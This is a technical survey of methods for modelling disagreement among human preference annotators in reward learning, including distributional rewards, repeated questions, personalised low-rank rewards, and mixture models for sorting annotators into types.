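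Reward models for language systems fall between these cases. A neural network uses the same parameters for every prompt, so it can carry information from one prompt to another, but its rewards are not a weighted sum of features known in advance. Chidambaram and colleagues list identifiability beyond linear rewards as an open question. The 2k limit that Li and colleagues cite doesn't answer it, because that limit applies to the outputs for a single prompt and doesn't account for what a network could learn from other prompts.

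### A spread of scores for each output

A learner can also represent disagreement without assuming any types. In *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), the reward model gives each output a distribution of possible scores instead of a single number. The distribution is meant to cover hidden context, including who the annotator was, which instructions they followed and any noise in their judgment.

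The paper tries two forms. In the mean-and-variance form, each output has a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s. The model draws a score for each output independently, and the higher score wins, which gives

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ(A) − μ(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In the categorical form, the model chooses a set of evenly spaced scores and assigns each output a probability for every score. The chance that A wins is the total probability of all combinations in which A's score is higher, plus half the probability of a tie. In both forms, training makes the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

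Comparisons can provide some evidence about the spread of an output's scores, because an output with a wide spread wins close to half the time against both good and bad rivals. For example, if an output has a mean score of 0 and two rivals have means of 1 and −1, all with a standard deviation of 1, the output beats the better rival 24% of the time and the worse one 76% of the time. If the output's standard deviation rises to 5, those figures become 42% and 58%.

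To measure hidden context across a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues calculate

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within outputs)

A value near 1 means that the outputs explain nearly all the variation in scores, and a lower value suggests that something missing from the data affects the judgments.

They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic in which half of the comparisons record which response was more helpful and honest, and the other half which was less harmful. They trained models on each half and on both together, without telling the combined model which instruction applied:

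| Training data | r², mean-and-variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both combined | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the two goals lowered r² in both models, as expected if the method detects hidden context. But the two models give very different values for the same data, and the categorical model's value for harmlessness alone equals the other model's value for the mixture, so no fixed value of r² indicates conflicting goals. The researchers could recognise 0.53 as low because they had also trained models on each goal separately. A learner with only the combined data would lack that baseline. The hidden context was also a difference in instructions, so a single annotator who followed both sets at different times could produce the same fall in r².

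The spread can be useful even if its cause is unknown. The researchers collected pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which try to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful response above the safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data did so 25.1% of the time. The categorical model did so 32.1% of the time with average scores, but 13.4% with scores from the low end of each response's distribution. Using the low end penalizes responses that are helpful but harmful, because they do very badly on one of the two goals.

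### Fixing the scale with anchor labels

Comparisons alone can't determine how wide the spread is. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every mean and every standard deviation by the same number leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. If two outputs have means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, the better one wins 76% of the time, and it still does if the means are 10 and 0 and the standard deviations are 10. Adding a constant to all the means doesn't change the probabilities either.

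Rescaling everything by one factor wouldn't change r², because r² is a ratio. But annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, so each prompt could have its own factor and constant, which would change r² without changing any prediction. Only the network's tendency to treat similar prompts alike limits this. When two outputs split annotators evenly, equal means fit the data with any spread, so the model can't be used to tell whether those annotators are undecided or strongly divided.

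Fang and colleagues solve the scaling problem by adding a different kind of question. For each response, two anchor labels record whether its quality is above a low threshold and whether it is above a high one, much like sorting responses into bad, normal and good. If q₁ and q₂ are the chances of passing thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, and z₁ and z₂ are the points at which Φ equals q₁ and q₂, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

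μ = τ₁ + s × z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. A response that passes the low threshold 84% of the time and the high one 50% of the time has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it instead passes the low threshold 69% of the time and the high one still 50%, the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 2. The two thresholds provide the zero point and unit of measurement that comparisons lack. In a simulation, the method recovered both the means and the spreads, while models trained only on comparisons did not.

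The proof relies on the probability that a response passes each threshold as judgments vary. The paper's experiments on real preference datasets get anchor labels from other reward models or language-model judges. The researchers turn these judgments into one score per response and compare it with the thresholds, so a response gets the same labels however much people disagree about it. The resulting spread may help train a better reward model, but its scale doesn't come from human disagreement. Labels from many human annotators could supply that scale. Even then, one annotator whose opinion of a response changed from day to day could pass it at each threshold just as often as a group of annotators who disagreed with each other.

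## What changes when two answers are known to come from the same person?

*Learning Populations of Parameters* (Tian, Kong and Valiant, 2017) shows how much a second flip can reveal, using the example of a large box of possibly biased coins, each flipped twice. If about a quarter of the coins land heads twice, a quarter land tails twice and half give one of each, nearly all the coins must be close to fair. Heads come up half the time, so the coins are fair on average. A coin with a chance p of landing heads gives one head and one tail with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2, reached only when p is 1/2. If the coins differed much, matching pairs would therefore outnumber mixed ones.

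Anonymous answers can't distinguish undecided annotators from firmly divided ones, but a developer can tell them apart by asking each annotator the same question twice and keeping the two answers together. Undecided annotators who pick at random will match their first answer half the time, while firmly divided annotators will match it every time. If ten annotators all repeated their first answer, random choice would be a poor explanation, since the chance of it producing that result is only 1 in 1,024.

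### Disagreement between people and within one person

Saravanan and colleagues prove that repeats like these determine τ, the persistent disagreement. Score an answer of A as +1 and an answer of B as −1, and let Y₁ and Y₂ be one annotator's two answers. The annotator's lean, m, is their average score over many attempts at the question. If the two answers are independent apart from coming from the same person, their product averages m² for that annotator. Across the population, the product therefore averages the mean of m², while a single answer averages μ. This gives

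Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = (mean of m²) − μ² = variance of m = τ

We can't estimate the mean of m² from anonymous data. Squaring a single answer doesn't help, because the result is 1 whatever the annotator's lean.

The product is +1 when two answers match and −1 when they differ, so it averages 1 minus twice the rate of disagreement. For answers from two different people, it averages μ². Subtracting one from the other gives a simpler rule:

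(disagreement between two people) − (disagreement between one person's two answers) = τ/2

Suppose half of annotators say yes to a question 80% of the time and the other half say yes 20% of the time. Overall, half the answers are yes, so two people picked at random agree 50% of the time. One person asked twice gives the same answer 68% of the time, whichever group they belong to, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The gap of 18 percentage points means that τ is 0.36.

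The rule also separates the three populations that look identical in an anonymous 60/40 split:

| Population | Two people agree | One person's answers agree | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses A 60% of the time | 52% | 52% | 0 |
| 60% always choose A and 40% always choose B | 52% | 100% | 0.96 |
| 20% always choose A and 80% have no preference | 52% | 60% | 0.16 |

Large differences take few repeats to detect. In the 80/20 example, about 30 repeated pairs put the gap at twice its standard error, if the developer already knows the overall split accurately. If the groups instead said yes 60% and 40% of the time, one person's answers would agree 52% of the time, and detecting the gap would take about 2,500 pairs. Saravanan and colleagues' guarantee, which holds for every population, is more demanding. It requires about 270 repeated pairs and 1,080 anonymous answers to estimate τ to within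 0.36 with 95% confidence.

The repeated answers can be spread over many questions. If two people answer each question and one of them answers it twice, the average gap across questions gives the average τ, even though each question has too few answers to give a reliable τ on its own.

Repeating a question to the same annotator can't separate someone who has no preference and picks at random from someone who leans neither way. Letting annotators decline to answer directly reveals how many have no answer to give. In Saravanan and colleagues' simulation, a rule that used repeats without the option to decline confused questions on which many people had no answer with other kinds, while one that used the option without repeats couldn't separate noise from lasting division. Only a rule with both reliably identified when to average out disagreement, when to personalise and when to ask further.

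### What a few answers per person can show

Two answers per person show how much people differ, but not in what way. If 18% of a population always say yes, 18% always say no and 64% toss a coin, one person's two answers agree 68% of the time, exactly as in the 80/20 example. A third answer doesn't help, because in both populations 26% of people say yes three times, 24% twice, 24% once and 26% never. A fourth answer distinguishes the populations, because all four answers match for 44.0% of people in the one with coin-tossers and 41.1% in the 80/20 one. With about 1,200 people, that difference would be two standard errors.

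Tian and colleagues explain why. Each person has some chance p of saying yes, and the aim is to recover how p varies across the population. The probability that a person gives any particular number of yeses in t answers is a polynomial in p of degree at most t. The data therefore depend only on the first t moments of the distribution of p, which are the averages of p, p² and so on up to pᵗ. The two populations above share their first three moments and differ in the fourth.

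To estimate the average of pᵏ, Tian and colleagues take every set of k answers from the same person and calculate the share of sets that contain only yeses. Their algorithm then searches for a distribution of p whose moments match these averages. They measure its error as the average distance that the estimated values of p would have to move to match the true ones. With t answers from each of enough people, the error is at most about π/t, and no method can guarantee an expected error below 1/(4t), however many people answer. For ten answers per person, these limits are 0.31 and 0.025. For two answers, the upper limit is greater than 1, the largest possible error, so it guarantees nothing about the shape of the distribution. Two answers per person are still enough to estimate the variance, which depends only on the first two moments.

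Treating each person's share of yeses as their p works less well. If everyone answers twice by tossing a coin, about a quarter of people will seem to always say yes, a quarter to always say no and the rest to be undecided. The error of this approach shrinks only in proportion to 1/√t. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*, showed that choosing the distribution that makes the observed counts most probable also achieves an error of order 1/t when t is small relative to the logarithm of the number of people. This method still works with more answers per person, when estimates of the high moments become too noisy for Tian and colleagues' method. The paper traces the problem to F. M. Lord's work in the 1960s on psychological tests, in which many people each answered a few questions.

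Two matching answers from one annotator are weak evidence about that annotator until the developer knows how much annotators differ in general. Someone who has said yes twice will say yes a third time with a probability of 50% if everyone answers by tossing a coin, 76% in the 80/20 population, and 100% if everyone is firmly committed to one answer.

### Two different questions instead of a repeat

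Two answers from the same person can also be answers to different questions. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) assumes, as Chidambaram and colleagues do, that a reward is a weighted sum of features and that people differ in their weights. Each person's weights form a vector, θ, whose length is the same for everyone, so nobody has stronger preferences overall than anyone else. The developer can choose any difference in features, q, between the two outputs, and the person prefers the first output if θ · q is positive.

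With one comparison per person, the developer can learn the average weights, and therefore which output has the highest average reward. This is consistent with Shirali and colleagues' proof that anonymous data can't reveal how the average reward ranks outputs. Their proof relies on multiplying some people's rewards by a large number and adding indifferent people, and Ge and colleagues rule out both by assuming that everyone's weights have equal length.

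One comparison per person still can't reveal how much the weights vary, because two equal groups with opposite weights split evenly on every comparison, whatever those weights are. In general, single answers reveal how many more people hold a given set of weights than hold the opposite set, but not how many hold either.

Two comparisons per person are enough to identify the entire distribution of weights. To see how, suppose the developer picks q at random from all directions and scores the answer, Y, as +1 or −1. Yq then averages cθ, where θ is the person's weights and c depends only on the number of features (2/π for two features). Dividing Yq by c therefore gives a very noisy estimate of θ that is right on average.

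Suppose the developer wants to know whether people who like brevity also like warmth. This requires the average product of the two weights. Two answers from the same person give two estimates with independent errors. Multiplying the brevity weight from one estimate by the warmth weight from the other gives the right product on average, much as Y₁Y₂ gives m² when someone answers the same question twice. Multiplying the two weights from a single estimate doesn't work, because both contain the same noise.

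The same approach extends to every moment, and all the moments together determine the distribution. With suitable scoring, a single answer can estimate any product of an odd number of weights, such as a cube. Any product of an even number of weights splits into two parts with an odd number of weights each, so the developer can estimate each part from a different answer by the same person.

Two answers from each person can determine every moment if the questions differ, but only two moments if the question is repeated. A repeated question has three possible results (two yeses, one or none), whose shares give only two independent numbers. With different questions, there are endless pairs to ask about, and the linear model makes all the answers depend on the same few weights. In the basic version of Ge and colleagues' model, people answer without noise, so repeating a question would add no information.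 Their paper extends the result to Bradley–Terry noise.

Identifying the full distribution this way may take an impractical number of people. For the kth moment with d features, the number of people required by the paper's guarantee grows roughly as d to the power k/2 (rounded up) if each person answers k comparisons, but as (d + 1) to the power 3k + 2 if each answers only two. For the fourth moment with ten features, those terms are 100 and about 400 trillion. These are upper bounds, so a better method might need far fewer people. The second moment is enough to show how much people differ, and estimating it takes a number of people roughly proportional to d when each answers two comparisons.

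Ge and colleagues also show that a single answer per person can identify the distribution if it records whether the person strongly prefers one output. With two equal groups whose weights are θ and −θ, half of people report a strong preference for the first output if the outputs differ in something they care about, and nobody does otherwise. This method depends on everyone meaning the same thing by "strongly". The results for ordinary comparisons are also hard to apply in practice, because a developer can't easily write two answers that differ in exactly one chosen combination of features.

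### Learning the spread without repeating a question

Shirali and colleagues use pairs of answers from the same person to estimate the variance in reward differences, which M-estimators can't recover from anonymous data. The two answers can be about different prompts, so nobody has to answer the same question twice.

They train a network, the joint likelihood model J, on pairs of comparisons that the same person answered. Given two comparisons, J predicts the probability that one annotator would choose the second output in both. After training, the developer enters the same comparison twice. If p is an annotator's chance of choosing the second output, the prediction J₁ estimates the average of p². The developer then enters the comparison once as before and once with its outputs swapped. This prediction, J₂, estimates the average of p(1 − p). Adding J₁ and J₂ gives the average of p, so the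 variance of p is J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)². Their Lemma 5.3 converts this into a variance of reward differences:

V = (J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)²) / σ′(Δr̄)²

where Δr̄ is the average reward difference and σ′ is the slope of the formula that turns reward differences into choices.

In the 80/20 population, J₁ is 0.34 and J₂ is 0.16, so the variance of p is 0.09. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the slope at an average difference of zero is 1/4, so the estimate V is 1.44. The true variance is 1.92, because the two groups have reward differences of about +1.39 and −1.39. The estimate is too low because the formula treats the logistic curve as a straight line. The error is much larger for strong preferences. For two equal groups with differences of +5 and −5, the true variance is 25, but the formula gives 3.9. The formula can therefore show that annotators differ, but not how far apart their rewards are when preferences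 are strong.

The method also depends on how well the network generalises. If no annotator in the training data answered the same question twice, the network must base its predictions for identical comparisons on what it learned about similar ones.

Shirali and colleagues use V to correct direct preference optimisation. They tested the correction in a simulation with three equally common annotator types, where two opposite responses had the highest average reward. The corrected version favoured those two responses, while ordinary direct preference optimisation favoured a response halfway between them.

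### Stable differences that are not values

A positive τ shows that annotators differ consistently, but annotators with the same values can differ consistently in how carefully they work. Suppose 70% of annotators pay attention and choose the better output 90% of the time, while the other 30% click at random. Answers from two different people then agree 66% of the time, and two answers from the same person agree 72% of the time. This makes τ 0.13, even though nobody prefers the worse output.

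Comparing each person's answers to different questions can help rule out carelessness as the only cause of disagreement. An answer scores +1 if it matches the majority and −1 if it doesn't. Careless annotators match the majority less often on every question, so if people differ only in care, their scores on any two questions have a positive covariance. A negative covariance means that people who side with the majority on one question tend to oppose it on the other, which carelessness alone can't explain. It could still come from style, for instance if some annotators always prefer the shorter response and the majority prefers it on only one of the two questions.

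Memory is a more serious problem for repeated questions. The covariance identity assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on the first, except through their lean. Suppose everyone tosses a coin the first time, but on the repeat, 36% of people remember their answer and give it again, while the rest toss again. The answers then agree 68% of the time, and the rule gives a τ of 0.36, the same as in the 80/20 population, although nobody has a preference.

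A longer gap between repeats gives annotators time to forget their first answers, but it also gives their standards time to change, which makes stable differences look smaller than they were. Asking different questions avoids remembered answers, but mood can still affect both answers if someone gives them in the same sitting.

### Links other than a name

All of these methods can be used without knowing who anyone is, as long as it is known which answers have the same source. Saravanan and colleagues describe a repeat as a minimal link of this kind. The source need not be a person. Tian and colleagues applied their method to about 8,000 litters of puppies to see whether the chance of a male varied between litters. The average chance was 0.497 and the average of its square was 0.249. If every litter had the same chance, the average square would be 0.247, and the paper concludes that the data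 are indistinguishable from a chance of one half for every litter. The paper also links elections in the same US county, and shots by a basketball player in the same game.

Preference data can contain similar links. A session identifier shows which answers someone gave in one sitting, and a batch of comparisons may all come from one annotator, as with the rankings used to train InstructGPT. Topic can also link answers if a developer sends medical prompts to one group of contractors and poems to another.

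If answers are linked only within a session, one annotator whose standards change between sessions will produce the same excess of matching answers as several annotators with fixed standards. To tell these cases apart, the developer needs to link each person's answers across sessions. Answers linked only by topic are even harder to interpret, because answers about medicine and poetry may differ due to the subject, the contractors, or both. The developer can separate these explanations by giving both groups of contractors some prompts on each topic.

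Even an unreliable link can carry information. Suppose two answers to the same question in a batch come from one person with probability ρ, and otherwise from two people drawn independently. Their covariance is then ρτ. If half of such pairs come from one person, the gap in the 80/20 example falls from 18 points to 9, and detecting it takes about 120 pairs instead of 30. If only a tenth do, it takes about 3,000. When ρ is unknown, the covariance gives only a lower bound on τ, because ρ is at most 1.

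## How are individual annotators and groups of annotators modelled?

With linked answers, a learner can model each annotator as well as measure how much they differ. The oldest model of this kind, which Dawid and Skene proposed in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), concerns errors rather than values. It is for cases where several clinicians assess the same patients and disagree. It assumes that each patient has one true category, which nobody observes, and that each clinician has a fixed probability of recording each category given the true one. The method estimates the true categories and the error rates together. Clinicians who usually match the likely truth get low error rates, and their assessments get more weight in estimating the true categories.

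For pairwise comparisons, this model would assume that one output is truly better. It can separate careful annotators from careless ones, but it can't represent two people who disagree and are both right by their own standards. An annotator who opposes the majority most of the time gets an error rate above 50%. The model then treats each of their answers as evidence for the output they rejected, so a consistent minority would increase its confidence in the majority's choices.

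Newer models drop the single true answer and give each annotator their own reward function.

### Shared reward functions and personal weights

Few annotators answer enough questions to train a reward model from scratch. In a low-rank model, all annotators share K reward functions, R₁ to R_K, and each annotator i has only a short list of weights. Their reward for output y to prompt x is

r_i(x, y) = w_i1 R₁(x, y) + … + w_iK R_K(x, y)

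The name refers to the table of every annotator's reward for every output. This table is the product of a small table of weights and a table of K shared rewards. Recommender systems use the same idea to predict what someone will like from a few of their own ratings and many ratings by other people.

Suppose R₁ rewards detail and R₂ rewards brevity, and a long output scores 2 points higher than a short one on R₁ but 1 point lower on R₂. For an annotator who gives R₁ a weight of 0.8 and R₂ a weight of 0.2, the reward difference is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 1.4, so they choose the long output 80% of the time. With the weights reversed, the difference is −0.4, and they choose it 40% of the time.

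Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, learn the shared functions and the weights together by minimising

Σ over annotators (1/n_i) Σ over comparisons log(1 + exp(−w_i · (R(x, y_c) − R(x, y_r))))

where y_c is the chosen output, y_r the rejected one, and n_i the number of comparisons by annotator i. This is the usual Bradley–Terry loss with a personal reward in place of the common one. Dividing by n_i gives every annotator the same influence, however many comparisons they made.

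For a new annotator, the developer keeps the shared functions fixed and fits only the K weights. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) does this with ordinary logistic regression, because the log-odds of each choice are a weighted sum of K known numbers. Freedman cites a finding by Shenfeld and colleagues that ten comparisons can be enough. Freedman proposes to keep adding new people's weights as a society's values change, and demonstrates this with simulated annotators from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries.

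In LoRe, each annotator's weights on the shared functions can't be negative and must add up to 1, so if one annotator likes exactly what another dislikes, the shared functions must include both a taste and its opposite. Freedman allows negative weights, so two such people can use the same function with opposite signs.

The number of shared functions, K, can differ from the number of kinds of people. Two shared functions could describe two groups with opposite tastes, or a thousand annotators who all have different weights. The evidence for several people is the spread of the annotators' weights, but part of that spread is estimation error. Even identical annotators would get different estimated weights if each answered only ten questions. A better test is whether an annotator's own weights predict their later answers more accurately than the average weights do.

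### A vector inferred from a few answers

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train an encoder network to infer an annotator's preferences from a few of their answers. The encoder takes several comparisons by the same person and returns a normal distribution over a vector z. A second network takes z and an output and returns a reward. The method requires a record of which answers came from the same person, but not that person's name.

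In each training step, the encoder reads some of an annotator's answers, the algorithm draws a z from the resulting distribution, and the reward network uses it to predict that annotator's choices. Training maximises

(expected log-probability of the choices, given z) − KL(q(z | answers), p(z))

Here q is the encoder's distribution and p is a fixed prior, the same for every annotator. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far q is from p. It penalises any information about the annotator that the vector carries.

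When a new annotator answers a few questions, the encoder computes their distribution without further training. The width of the distribution measures the remaining uncertainty, so a developer can choose the questions that should reduce it most. In a simulated control task, Poddar and colleagues needed half as many questions when they chose them this way.

The penalty on information can also make the method fail. If the encoder returns the prior for everyone, the penalty is zero, z carries no information about the annotator, and the reward network learns a single reward. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that this can happen when data are sparse and the reward network is very flexible. A model that learns a single reward is therefore weak evidence that annotators agree. Kim and Kim reduce the problem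 by creating fictitious annotators with the reversed preferences of real ones and using each real and fictitious pair to guide the encoder.

### Ideal points

Another approach, the ideal-point model, places annotators and outputs in the same space and assumes that people prefer whichever output is closer to their own position. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) traces this approach to political science and psychometrics. Ideal-point models suit tastes with a best value in the middle. Someone whose ideal answer is 200 words long prefers 150 words to 400, and also prefers 150 to 50. A weighted sum with length as its only feature could express only "longer is better" or "shorter is better".

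*PAL* (2024) represents each annotator by an ideal point *a*, which is a weighted average of K prototype points, p₁ to p_K. When an annotator compares two outputs, the probability of choosing the one closer to *a* rises with the difference between their squared distances from *a*.

This is closer to the low-rank model than it looks. If e is the position of an output, then

−‖e − a‖² = 2a · e − ‖e‖² − ‖a‖²

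The last term is the same for every output, so it cancels in comparisons. Since a is an average of the prototypes, the remaining terms are a weighted average of K shared reward functions, 2p_k · e − ‖e‖², with the annotator's own weights. This equivalence doesn't hold in the main version of PAL, which passes both positions through a neural network before measuring distance. Bose and colleagues show that a second version is a special case of the low-rank form. Either version can model a new annotator by fitting their weights over the existing prototypes.

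### Simulated and real annotators

Poddar and colleagues used simulated annotators in the language experiments that compared their method, variational preference learning, with a single reward. In the simplest experiment, two annotators ranked four kinds of pet and disagreed only about the middle two. On the comparisons where they disagreed, variational preference learning predicted every choice, while a single Bradley–Terry reward predicted 63%. With four annotators who each judged outputs by a different criterion, the figures were 61% and 53%. The researchers had removed comparisons on which all the annotators agreed, so these tests contain far more disagreement than an ordinary dataset would.

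Bose and colleagues compared the methods on both simulated and real annotators. The table gives the share of choices each model predicted correctly, averaged over annotators from training and new ones:

| Model | Simulated annotators with very diverse tastes | Real annotators comparing summaries | Real annotators in PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared reward | 86.4% | 60.0% | 62.5% |
| Variational preference learning | 86.5% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
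| PAL | 85.7% | 64.5% | 64.9% |
| LoRe | 93.8% | 65.6% | 71.0% |

The simulation favours LoRe because each simulated annotator's reward was a weighted average of ten existing reward models, and LoRe assumes that rewards have this form. The results for real people are better evidence. The summary dataset had 40 annotators, and the models were trained on 100 comparisons from each of 20 of them. PRISM had 1,286 annotators with about four training examples each.

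In PRISM, PAL's accuracy fell from 70.8% for annotators in the training data to 59.0% for new ones, below the 61.0% that a single reward achieved for the same people. Variational preference learning fell from 64.6% to 58.2%, while LoRe stayed at 71.0%. LoRe's ten-point gain over the single reward is surprisingly large for about four answers per new person. Swapping the weights between annotators would show how much of the gain comes from knowing the individual.

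### Sorting annotators into types

Mixture models assume that each annotator belongs to one of K types. Both the annotators' types and each type's preferences are unknown, so expectation–maximisation (EM) estimates them in alternation, using the current estimate of one to improve the other.

In their experiment with three-way choices, Chidambaram and colleagues used EM-DPO, an algorithm that applies EM to direct preference optimisation. It starts with K copies of the same language model, one per type, and assumes that each type makes up 1/K of the population. Because identical copies would fit every annotator equally well and never diverge, the researchers begin with a rough grouping from K-means, a standard clustering algorithm.

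In the E-step, the algorithm calculates how probable each annotator's answers are under each type's current model. It multiplies these probabilities together, multiplies the result by the type's share of the population, and divides by the total across types. For annotator i and type k, with population share η_k and m answers,

γ_ik = η_k P_k(answer 1) … P_k(answer m) / Σ_l η_l P_l(answer 1) … P_l(answer m)

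Suppose there are two types with equal shares, and an annotator has given three answers:

| | Type 1 | Type 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of first answer | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Probability of second answer | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Probability of third answer | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.192 | 0.120 |
| Product × share of 0.5 | 0.096 | 0.060 |
| Probability of belonging to the type | 0.615 | 0.385 |

The third answer counts against type 1, but the first two outweigh it.

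In the M-step, the algorithm updates each type's share of the population and its model. The new share is the average of that type's γ across annotators. The model trains on everyone's comparisons, weighted by γ, so this annotator's answers count 0.615 towards the first model and 0.385 towards the second. The algorithm then repeats the E-step and M-step. If type 1's share rose to 0.7 and nothing else changed, the same three answers would give the annotator a 0.789 probability of being type 1.

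The assignment quickly becomes more certain as the annotator gives more answers. With equal shares, 30 answers in the same pattern would raise the probability of type 1 to 99.1%. This assumes the answers are independent within each type, so the probability would be too high if a passing mood affected all 30. The developer can estimate a new annotator's type by running a single E-step on their answers, without retraining.

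Chidambaram and colleagues also tested EM-DPO on annotators simulated from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Each of 1,500 training annotators answered 32 questions, choosing answers with probabilities taken from their country's poll results. Averaged over the four countries, the best-matching model predicted 73.5% of choices, compared with 73.0% for a single model trained on everyone and 74.0% for models trained using the annotators' true countries. Because knowing the countries added only one percentage point, accuracy was a weak test of whether the clustering had worked. EM-DPO improved the reward margin, the average gap between the rewards of chosen and rejected answers, in every country.

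The simulation uses real polls but removes most of the disagreement between real people. If 84% of Mexicans support using the army against drug traffickers, every simulated Mexican supports it with a probability of 84%. This turns lasting differences between people in the same country into random noise, so only differences between countries can be found.

### Whole and leaky assignments

Hard clustering assigns each annotator entirely to their most probable type. Chidambaram and colleagues classify MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) as hard clustering. It learns a reward model for each group and trains one policy to maximise the reward of the worst-off group.

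Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, use a compromise that they call leaky EM. An annotator has a weight of 1 in training their most probable type and a small weight, 0.05 in the experiments, in training every other type. The annotator in the worked example would count as follows:

| Method | Weight in training type 1 | Weight in training type 2 |
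|---|---|---|
| EM-DPO | 0.615 | 0.385 |
| Hard clustering | 1 | 0 |
| Leaky EM | 1 | 0.05 |

The leak prevents a type with only a few members from fitting their answers too closely. Kim and colleagues prove that each round of leaky EM improves a single objective or leaves it unchanged. They tested the method on 30 simulated annotators who labelled the movements of simulated robots as good or bad. Removing the leak lowered the annotators' average satisfaction with the resulting policies in all four environments, for example from 0.577 to 0.551 for a two-legged walker. They leave tests with real people to future work.

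Hard clustering can create types where none exist. Suppose every annotator answers the same question three times by tossing a coin, and the algorithm puts those with two or three yeses in one group and the rest in another. On average, the first group has said yes 75% of the time and the second 25%. When the algorithm then reassigns each annotator to the group that best explains their answers, nobody moves, so it stops with two apparently opposed types. With a leak of 0.05, the figures are still 73% and 27%. Ordinary EM can avoid this mistake because it allows for the chance that either type produced each set of answers. With enough annotators, the best-fitting two-type model gives both types a 50% chance of saying yes.

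### Choosing the number of types

All these algorithms need a value for K before they start. Kim and colleagues leave the choice to whoever deploys the robots, because each type needs its own policy and regulators may require every policy to be validated. That is a sensible way to choose K, but it doesn't measure how many kinds of people there are.

Likelihood on the training data can't show whether there is one type of annotator or several. A two-type model with identical types is equivalent to a one-type model, so the best fit with two types is always at least as good. The learner needs to penalise types that only fit chance patterns.

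The most direct way to choose K, the number of types, is to hold out some of each annotator's answers and see which K predicts them best. In the previous section's 80/20 population, where two equal groups lean opposite ways, a one-type model predicts an annotator's third answer correctly half the time, while a two-type model given the first two answers is right 68% of the time. Testing on a fourth answer also reveals the mistake hard clustering made with the coin-tossers. The two-type model predicts 75% yeses from one group and 25% from the other, but both give 50%, so its average log loss is 0.84 per answer, compared with 0.69 for a one-type model.

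The held-out answers must come from annotators whose other answers are in the training data. For new annotators, the model can base its predictions only on each type's share of the population, so the test loses most of the information in the links between answers from the same annotator.

Held-out data don't always show clearly how many annotator types to use. Chidambaram and colleagues compared values of K, the number of types, on validation data from each simulated group. Accuracy showed no trend, while the reward margin peaked at four types or rose only slightly beyond that. They chose four for both datasets, although one contained four countries and the other three personalities.

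Information criteria use all the data for fitting and charge for each parameter instead. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is

BIC = −2 log L + p log n

where L is the likelihood, p the number of parameters and n the number of data points. The model with the lowest value wins. In the 80/20 population, one type has one parameter, the chance of a yes, while two types have three: two chances and a population share. If each annotator answers three times, the second type lowers −2 log L by about 0.33 per annotator. With 100 annotators, the reduction of 33 easily exceeds the extra charge of 9.2, so BIC selects two types. With ten, the reduction of 3.3 is less than the charge of 4.6, and BIC selects one.

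Adding more annotators doesn't always lead to the right number of types. The previous section's three-group population, in which most people answer by tossing a coin, produces each set of three answers as often as the 80/20 population does. Two types therefore fit as well as three with fewer parameters, so BIC would select two even with a million annotators.

Neural networks have too many parameters for BIC to be useful. If a second type adds a million parameters and there are 10,000 comparisons, the penalty rises by about 9.2 million, but even a perfect model could lower −2 log L by only about 14,000 compared with guessing. BIC would always select one type, whatever the annotators were like. BIC makes more sense when each type adds only a few weights over fixed reward functions.

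### Letting the number of types grow

A Dirichlet process prior lets the number of types grow with the data. If annotators are added one at a time, the one who follows the first n starts a new type with probability α/(n + α), and otherwise joins an existing type with probability proportional to its size. The annotators' answers then make some groupings more probable than others. With α set to 1, the expected number of types under the prior alone is about five for 100 annotators and 7.5 for 1,000.

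Choi and Kim used this prior in *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (2012). Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from how someone behaves. Their method handles behaviour records that may come from people with different goals. All the actions in one record come from the same person, so they are linked in the same way as an annotator's answers.

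The Dirichlet process prior is useful for describing varied data but risky for counting types. In *A Simple Example of Dirichlet Process Mixture Inconsistency for the Number of Components* (2013), Miller and Harrison studied data drawn from a single normal distribution. They proved that as the data grow, the probability the model assigns to there being only one cluster goes to 0 instead of 1. The model keeps adding small clusters that hardly affect its predictions. A learner that used this prior to infer whether there is one type of annotator or several could therefore become increasingly confident that there are several when there is only one.

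### Stability across random starts

EM can stop at a solution that small changes don't improve but that is far from the best. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm's result depends on where it starts. Running it many times from different starting points, and matching up the arbitrary labels "type 1" and "type 2" across runs, shows whether it keeps finding the same groups. If the groups change from run to run, the group an annotator is assigned to means little, even if each run fits the data well.

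Stable groups may not be real types. Suppose annotators vary evenly along one dimension, from those who want very short answers to those who want very long ones. An algorithm with two types will split them near the middle almost every time, although there is no gap there. If they vary equally in many directions, no split is better than another, and the groups will change with the starting point. Stability therefore depends partly on the shape of the variation.

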